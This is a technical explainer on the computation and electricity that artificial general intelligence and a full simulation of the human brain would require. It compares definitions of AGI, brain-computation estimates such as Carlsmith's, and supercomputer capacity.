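# The feasibility and energy cost of artificial general intelligence, and whether language models learn general knowledge

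## The three questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in the broad sense, an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as a capable human. The human brain does that work on 12 watts, according to Stiefel and Coggan (2023) in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, or 20 watts, according to *More than MACs* (2025), a comparison of brains with AI chips. The largest AI data centres have capacity for hundreds of megawatts. The biggest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had reached about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026, enough for about 52 million brains at 20 watts each.

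Writers compared the energy use of brains and computers long before chatbots. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, repeated an estimate by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain runs on 10 watts and an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. Five years later, Fischetti, in *Computers versus Brains*, compared the brain with the K computer, then the world's most powerful, which used as much electricity as 10,000 homes.

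The comparison alone doesn't show that electricity will run short before human-level AI arrives. As Epoch AI points out, a gigawatt site can run many jobs in parallel for many users, rather than doing one person's thinking, and the megawatt figures are for capacity, which a site does not always use.

The contrast involves three separate questions. How much computation, electricity and money would AGI require? Is it feasible to copy the one existing example of general intelligence, the human brain, by simulating it on a computer? And do language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, learn knowledge that carries over to situations unlike their training data? Researchers call this ability generalisation.

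Any estimate of what AGI would cost depends on an assumption about how it would be built, so the answers to the three questions are connected. Stiefel and Coggan start from the power that a supercomputer needs to simulate a piece of mouse cortex and scale up from there. Their figure therefore assumes that a machine of human ability must do as much computation as a brain. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak assumed instead that enlarging existing language models would be enough, and estimated how much larger they would have to be. His assumption relies on the models generalising. A model that can apply what it has learned to a new task needs only a few examples of that task. Otherwise it needs more data and more computation, both of which cost money.

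### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can take the place of human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Since then, people have used it for various kinds of highly capable AI, and the published definitions differ in ways that affect how much energy AGI would need.

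OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web covered it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The definition doesn't depend on how the systems acquired their skill, so a developer could collect large amounts of training data for each occupation in turn and the result would still qualify. The costs to estimate are the cost of building the system and the hourly cost of running it, compared with human wages. Boaz Barak suggested rough ceilings for each: a system that costs more than $100 billion to train may never get built, and one that costs $1,000 an hour to use is unlikely to replace workers at scale.

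Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task, which hides how well it generalises. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. If two systems have similar starting knowledge and similar practice on tasks that neither could know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page of a puzzle benchmark that grew out of Chollet's paper, ARC Prize uses this idea to define AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence. Chollet's paper, however, treated general intelligence as a matter of degree within some range of tasks,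 and called AGI in an absolute, universal sense an unsound goal.

Under the learning definition, the relevant measure is how many examples, how much computation and how much energy a system needs to learn a new skill, compared with a person. A system that does most paid jobs after millions of examples of each would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. A system that learns quickly but costs too much to run for paid work could meet only ARC Prize's.

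*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on ten broad, equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence testing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The definition is explicitly of human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so the energy to estimate is that of a system matching one educated person, without the specialist knowledge of a whole workforce.

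These differences matter when someone quotes a number. Stiefel and Coggan's main estimate is for a superintelligence that outperforms all eight billion people combined by a factor of three, so it is no guide to the power needed to match one person. The broad sense of AGI, a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as a capable human, is much closer to the definitions used by OpenAI and by Hendrycks and colleagues. However, it only requires the system to match humans, while OpenAI's definition requires it to outperform them. A single working system would meet the broad definition even if nobody could afford to deploy a million copies.

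### Units of computation and energy

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate, like distance and speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* converts a rate to an amount for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak rate of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak, because chips wait for memory and for one another. At 30%, the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

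Written out, that number has 21 digits, beginning with 81 and followed by zeros, so it is easier to write using a power of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity a thousand times larger is three orders of magnitude larger. Estimates in this field are so rough that two figures that differ by a factor of two hardly disagree. Epoch AI labels a figure "confident" when it expects to be right within a factor of three, and "speculative" when it expects to be right within a factor of about 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude, in either direction.

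Electricity is also measured as both a rate and an amount. A watt is a rate, one joule of energy per second. A watt-hour is an amount, the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over its first twenty years. A 1,037-megawatt data centre at full load uses that much in twelve seconds. Totals for whole industries are given in terawatt-hours, or trillions of watt-hours. *TokWatt* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency estimate that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to a steady draw of some 47 gigawatts.

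Training is the process that produces a model, and it uses energy once per model. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it uses energy every time. A thinking brain is comparable to inference. The counterpart of training is less obvious, but it might be a childhood, or all of the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. A common mistake is to compare the energy used to train a model with the wattage of a brain. This confuses training with inference, and the ratio is meaningless because energy is an amount and wattage is a rate.

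For language models a simple rule gives the computation of both. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rule by counting operations:

1. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter.
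2. In training, a second pass runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter.
3. Training compute, the total for the run, is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) includes a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, which needs 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule also holds at much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25.

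Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. A model has therefore used as much computation for inference as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A popular model can easily use more computation for inference than for training.

The rule has limits. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts, so only the active parameters count. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the context (the stretch of text the model can take into account at once). That was safe with contexts of 1,024 tokens. By their criterion, the omitted term is small only when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token) is well above one twelfth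 of the context length. For a context of 128,000 tokens, the width would have to be well above 10,700, so the rule can undercount noticeably for long documents and long agent sessions. The rule also gives only FLOP, and converting that to kilowatt-hours or dollars requires knowing the chips and how busy they were.

### How developers make a language model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, split it into tokens, and train the network on next-token prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the next token given the ones before. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. The result of pretraining, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

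Post-training comes next. Meta ran several rounds, each combining supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses to instructions, with a method that shifts the model towards the responses that people preferred in side-by-side comparisons. Meta also trained the model to use tools at this stage. It chose not to use reinforcement learning in 2024, saying that it tended to be less stable and harder to scale. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a scoring procedure rates each attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

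*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an additional training stage, midtraining, in leading coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5. In this stage, the base model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work before post-training begins. *MidTool* (2026) midtrained Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20.3 billion tokens weighted towards tool use, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The resulting models beat the official Qwen3 versions on a test of tool use. *ÜberWeb* reports that Qwen3's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so midtraining made a visible difference to what the models could do with less than a thousandth as many tokens as the first stage.

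To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that gives it a goal, carries out the commands it writes (such as a web search or a code test), returns the results as new text, and repeats until the job is finished. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test this whole system, since the model is only one component and outsiders often can't separate it from the rest. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent in better software, which is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

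"Next-token prediction" therefore describes only part of how developers train today's systems. It covers pretraining and, in a formal sense, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, which apply much the same method to more carefully chosen text. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to score well on a task, and the successful answer need not appear anywhere in the training data. People probably still use the label because the finished model produces its output one token at a time. But an argument about what pure next-token prediction can never achieve needs a further step before it applies to a system that has also been trained with reinforcement learning. The extra stages also complicate cost estimates. Reinforcement learning uses computation to generate attempts before the model can learn from them, and an estimate based only on pretraining tokens leaves that computation out.

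### Simulation and emulation

In brain research, the terms "simulation" and "emulation" are easily confused. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches the outputs of a nervous system but may not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. "Simulation" can also mean any computer model, simple or detailed, that reproduces some activity of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons). In that wider sense, emulations are a small subset of simulations.

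Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a brain emulation, the stricter term. It must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses between them), represent the different types of cell, and work at the timescale on which neurons fire. Each neuron may be as simple as a "point neuron", a unit with no shape or internal parts. For a whole brain, they require at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. Size alone is not enough. A supercomputer can run a network with as many units as a human brain has neurons, but no one has a human connectome to wire it by, and Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility tests.

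Stiefel and Coggan use "simulation" and "emulation" almost the other way round from the brain emulation report. They call a biologically detailed model a simulation, and a model that performs the same computation without the precise biology an emulation. They estimate that an emulation in this sense might need a thousand times less energy than a simulation. In the brain emulation report, emulation is the more demanding option, so the terms need to be translated before comparing resource estimates from the two sources.

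## How much computation the human brain performs

Researchers can estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same jobs as a human brain. They can't measure the brain's speed directly in FLOP/s, because neurons do not multiply floating-point numbers and neuroscientists don't know what most brain circuits compute. The most thorough attempt at an estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

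Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computation would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, and compared the problem to building a bridge. If the only bridge you know contains 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. An estimate based on the brain has the same limitation, because evolution may not have found the way to think that uses the least computation.

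The report uses four methods to estimate how much computation the brain performs. The mechanistic method counts signalling events in the brain, and the functional method scales up from a brain region whose function machines can partly perform. The limit method divides the brain's power by the minimum energy a computation requires, and the communication method starts from how much information the brain moves.

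### Counting synaptic events

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. At a synapse, where the fibre meets another neuron, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters for behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the biology.

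The basic calculation has three inputs:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each synapse receives on average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.
3. Each event needs 1 to 100 FLOP, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes a single addition. The high figure accounts for complications such as the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds, for which one engineer allowed 40 FLOP. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 3 × 10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP/s.

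Several older estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons spike around 100 times per second. The brain's energy supply makes that very unlikely. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a breakdown of the brain's energy use from a 2003 paper by Peter Lennie. Neurons use 28% of the energy to maintain their resting potential, the voltage across the cell membrane that lets them respond quickly, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) use another 10% to maintain theirs. Spikes use much less, about 13%. Releasing and recycling the chemical transmitters, together with moving calcium, uses about 1%.

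Spikes use energy, so the brain's energy supply limits the average firing rate. Citing a paper by Lennie, Sandberg puts the limit at 3.1 spikes per second per neuron, beyond which the brain would need more energy than it normally consumes. Carlsmith cites the same paper for a limit of 1.8, and adds that 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses. Both limits rule out an average of 100. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy each spike uses. Sandberg concludes that no more than about 1% of neurons can fire at the same time, so the brain probably relies on sparse representations, in which a small subset of cells carries each piece of information. Electrode recordings can make neurons seem more active on average than they are, because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

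Sandberg also reports a simpler energy budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. It assumes that 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and use 10^-10 joules per spike, or 10 watts in total. Another 10^15 synapses each handle one signal a second at 10^-14 joules, which adds 10 watts and brings the total to 20. Sandberg considers this close to Lennie's breakdown, which seems generous because Meier's budget omits the energy needed to maintain resting potentials. The energy figures per spike and per signal are probably accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

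The weakest assumption in the mechanistic estimate is that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at 1 FLOP per update the total is at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the choice to count spikes.

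### How detailed a neuron has to be

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists' models of firing range from simple to very detailed, and the choice among them changes the estimate much more than the uncertainty about synapses does. The figures below are Carlsmith's, rounded and scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
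|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model: equations for the ion currents, with the cell as a single compartment | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10^10 | 10^21 |
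| The detailed model itself, with the cell's branches divided into many compartments | 10^13 (very rough) | 10^24 |

The brain's computational requirement grows by eleven orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom, although the number of neurons stays the same. It could exceed even the last row, because a biophysical model can always include more chemistry.

The seven-layer network is the best evidence for a high estimate. David Beniaguev and colleagues built it in 2020 to predict, millisecond by millisecond, what a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron would do. They needed such a large network only because the neuron model included NMDA receptors. When they removed those receptors' currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that a neuron's branches, its dendrites, do some of the processing that determines whether the cell fires.

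Carlsmith gives several reasons for not treating the result as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough, and they were predicting voltages and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's work may not require. A system that is hard to predict also isn't necessarily a powerful computer. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Carlsmith also cites simpler models that predict neurons' firing fairly well, though often for cells in a dish or in the retina. He uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure of 10^17 as a high estimate, and suspects many computational neuroscientists would consider it more than enough.

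Learning adds less computation than one might expect. Some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are rare compared with the brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second. Gradient descent, the standard training method for artificial networks, adds about as much computation as running the network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, and nothing extra for glia, electrical synapses and other kinds of signalling. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one needed as much computation as a neuron, they would only about double the total.

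There is also reason to think that counting synaptic events overestimates the brain's computation. Suppose engineers who did not understand Nvidia's V100 graphics chip estimated its speed by counting transistors. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch about 10^9 times a second. At 1 FLOP per transistor per switch, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the real figure of about 10^14. Estimates based on neurons could be too high for a similar reason. One study found that activity in local networks of thousands of cells varied along only about ten independent dimensions, as if many cells were carrying the same few signals. However, counting synaptic events could give too low a figure if the crucial processing happens below the level of the synapse.

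### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method doesn't require knowing which biological details matter. If a program can do what a piece of the brain does, the amount of computation it uses is enough for that piece's task, and the remaining problem is how to scale that amount up to the whole brain.

The retina is a good candidate for scaling up to the whole brain because its inputs and outputs are known. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated it as a detector of edges and motion. He assumed one million output fibres, 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per second, or 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina also does things Moravec left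 out, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith was very unsure how those networks would scale from a few cells to a million, and thought they might use much more computation than the retina's task requires.

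Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex, starting with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, and running the classifier at that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For the middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that matching people fully would take 100 times as much, and that classification uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

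The similarity between that range and the mechanistic one is weak evidence that either is correct. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), calls the two key inputs "very made-up". It also isn't clear that classification is a separable function of the visual cortex, since activity there also reflects movement, prediction and learning.

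### Dividing the power supply by the Landauer limit

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, 310 K, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

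Sandberg gives 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the same quantity and gets 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, but the correct limit is 7 × 10^21. The error probably came from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one, which gives almost exactly Sandberg's energy figure. It changes the result by a factor of 2.3, which hardly matters when other estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

Converting erasures into FLOP also requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, the limit stays at 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each erases eight bits, the limit is about 10^21 FLOP/s, and if each erases as many as the multiplier circuits in present-day chips do, it is about 10^19 FLOP/s.

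These numbers apply to a conventional computer that runs on 20 watts, so they are not firm upper bounds for the brain. The brain might not work by erasing bits as a chip does, and in theory a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures. Imitating such a machine with ordinary FLOP could take more operations than the limit. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain would need more than the limit. He based this partly on the confidence of several experts and partly on the likelihood that biological hardware wastes a good deal of energy on each useful step, rather than on Landauer's principle itself.

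### Communication, memory and the choice of unit

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, since a fast processor is of little use if its data arrives late. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine follows each second as it searches a huge random network. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, give it a score of about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. The record for a computer in November 2014 was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

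AI Impacts argues that communication in the brain is easier to measure than computation, because most long-distance messages travel as spikes, which scientists can count. It also estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, which suggests that moving information is a constraint.

AI Impacts converted TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio in eight top supercomputers, about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, which gives the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio is the weak point of the estimate because it reflects how engineers chose to balance supercomputers and may have little bearing on brains. The estimate also uses nearly the same synapse counts and firing rates as the mechanistic method, so it isn't an independent check on those figures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain's communication capacity was comparable to a V100's or lower, which suggests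 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

FLOP/s doesn't measure memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, storing the synaptic strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and bandwidth are plentiful, so a machine that reaches them may still have too little of either. The operations also differ in precision, since a standard FLOP handles 32-bit numbers, while a synapse's strength may hold only about five bits of information.

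Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that researchers may be unable to state the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They call this the BioFlop, a term from Stiefel and Coggan's earlier paper. They expect it to be hard to define because biological computing is analogue, and they do not offer a value. They also reproduce a comparison in which energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons on AI chips but only in proportion to that number in brains. If that is right, there could be no fixed conversion rate between synaptic events and FLOP, because the rate would change with the size of the network.

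This objection is stronger against claims about efficiency than against Carlsmith's estimate. Even if the brain performs no FLOP, it makes sense to ask how many FLOP/s a computer needs to write a program or review a scientific paper as well as a person.

### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain on its tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, and found the arguments that its range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

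These are one person's degrees of belief. The report acknowledges that Carlsmith is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. The separate ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning all come out near 10^13 to 10^17, partly because Carlsmith started with one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, 10^15 seems a reasonable central guess if it isn't treated as a measurement.

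By this estimate, fast enough computers already existed in 2020. A V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and reached 10^14 FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and reached 4 × 10^17. Carlsmith did not conclude that human-level AI was near, because creating the software was a separate problem and training a system takes far more computation than running it. Later forecasts of training costs start from Carlsmith's figures.

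### How close the brain is to the physical limits

Forecasters of AI also disagree about how much more efficient than a brain a computer could ever be. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the brain's computation, as Sandberg's calculations show. One of them uses a simple mathematical model in which each spike loses about one bit of information. At one spike per neuron per second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, for which the Landauer minimum is about 3 × 10^-10 watts. The brain uses 20 watts, about 67 billion times that minimum.

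Sandberg's other calculation assumes that every synapse does the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. With the corrected Landauer figure, each synapse's share of the 20 watts allows about 8 million erasures per second, only seven times as many, so on this calculation the brain appears close to the maximum possible efficiency. Meier's figure of 10^-14 joules per synaptic signal is roughly three million times the energy needed to erase one bit, which falls between Sandberg's two results. Carlsmith quotes a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, a range that includes Meier's figure.

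Those who think the brain is close to the energy limit mean a practical limit, well above Landauer's. A real device must use extra energy to be reliable and to move bits along wires, which takes more the further they travel. A conventional chip stores connection strengths in memory and must move them to the processor, whereas a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place. On this view, a very efficient AI computer would have to be built much like a brain, with memory and processing together.

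Critics argue that a wire has no fixed minimum energy loss per metre, and that ordinary network cables seem to carry bits for less energy than some versions of the theory allow. Defenders reply that charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, and that the capacitance of real wires matches the theory well. A deeper objection is that the estimate of the brain's computation includes every operation a computer would need to copy its circuits. On that count the brain runs its own circuits efficiently, but thinking may not require all those operations.

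If the practical limit is a million times beyond the brain's efficiency, chips could match the brain's efficiency and then double it another 20 times. At the historical pace Sandberg quotes, one doubling every 1.57 years, this would take about 31 years, or much less if AI sped up chip design. Each doubling would allow more or faster AI on the same electricity. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that matched its efficiency would have little room to improve, and later gains in capability would have to come from better algorithms or more electricity.

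Even then, the limit might not hold AI back much. Birds fly efficiently, but people built faster aircraft by burning more fuel. A machine that matched one person on a kilowatt would use fifty times as much power as a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost about $880 a year, far less than a salary. Sandberg also doubts that a machine would need to repeat the brain's work. A person takes about an hour to add a thousand numbers, with billions of neurons firing, while a computer takes microseconds.

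## What it takes to run a model of a whole human brain

A brain simulation repeats the brain's work neuron by neuron, including any that may be unnecessary for thinking. It therefore takes much more computation than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered probably enough to match the brain's abilities. The estimates below for simulating a human brain in real time range from about 7 to 146 megawatts, depending mostly on how often the computer updates the synapses. Existing data centres have that much power, although both figures leave out a good deal.

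### How a brain simulation computes

The program divides the neurons among many processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), and advances the network in short time steps, typically of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. In each step:

1. Each processor updates the state of its own neurons. In the simplest models the state is a single number, the membrane voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value and shifts with any incoming current. For example, if the voltage is 10 millivolts above rest and the drift has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond step without input reduces the gap by a twentieth, to 9.5 millivolts.
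2. The processor updates the synapses. In all but the simplest models, a spike's effect rises and fades, so the processor must keep track of each synapse's current state.
3. If a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the program resets its voltage.
4. The processor looks up which other processors hold neurons that the spiking cell connects to, and sends them a message. They deliver the spike to the right synapses.

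*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to send these messages. Each GPU keeps a stand-in for every neuron on another GPU that connects to one of its own neurons. When that neuron spikes, its GPU sends only the stand-in's position in a shared table, and the receiving GPU treats the spike as if the stand-in had fired locally. The messages are short, but a large network produces many of them, and the GPUs have to stay synchronized.

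### What each kind of neuron costs

The hardware and modelling chapters by Zanichelli and colleagues give the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. The last column of the table scales those figures up to 86 billion neurons running in real time.

| Neuron model | What the computer tracks | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
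| Izhikevich, coarse time steps | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10 to 40 | 10^15 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and the state of the ion channels | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | The same, for five connected parts of the cell | About 3,450 | 3 × 10^17 |

The leaky integrate-and-fire model in the steps above leaves out the ion channels and the cell's shape. It can't produce bursts of spikes, for instance. The Izhikevich model can, but its behaviour may change with the length of the time step, and accurate runs with short steps can require hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. In that case it loses most of its advantage over Hodgkin-Huxley.

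A multi-compartment model also calculates how the voltage in each part of the cell affects its neighbours. This lets a branch produce local spikes, or respond only when two inputs arrive together. Some models have thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. At the most detailed level, researchers can simulate the individual atoms in an ion channel, but these simulations usually cover less than a few microseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the method unrealistic even for a single neuron.

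### The estimate for a human brain

Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation requires. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits of storage, depending on the level of detail. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 67 trillion ordinary FLOP/s. The low end of the computing range would take about 15 H100s, and the high end about 15 quadrillion.

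Zanichelli and colleagues repeat this range and call the requirements "radically uncertain". They work out two scenarios as reference points. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The "moderately complex" one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. Neither is an upper limit, because both leave out glia, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and long-term changes in the synapses, so a brain simulated either way could not form new memories.

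The data that accompany the report give these costs for the moderately complex scenario, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 14 exaFLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Each synapse takes only 8 FLOP per step, but there are 10,000 steps per second. The total is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, mainly because that figure includes computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, not at every step.

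Maximilian Schons, one of the report's two lead authors, later estimated that a model of a human brain with the simplest neurons would need about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. He gave these round numbers in a footnote in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press. The computing requirement is nearly as high as in the moderately complex scenario, probably because simpler neurons save little when synapses account for most of the computation.

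### Why memory is the bottleneck

El Capitan, a US supercomputer, runs at 1.74 exaFLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could store the whole model, but it would be too slow by less than a factor of ten. These figures don't include the time it takes to move the data.

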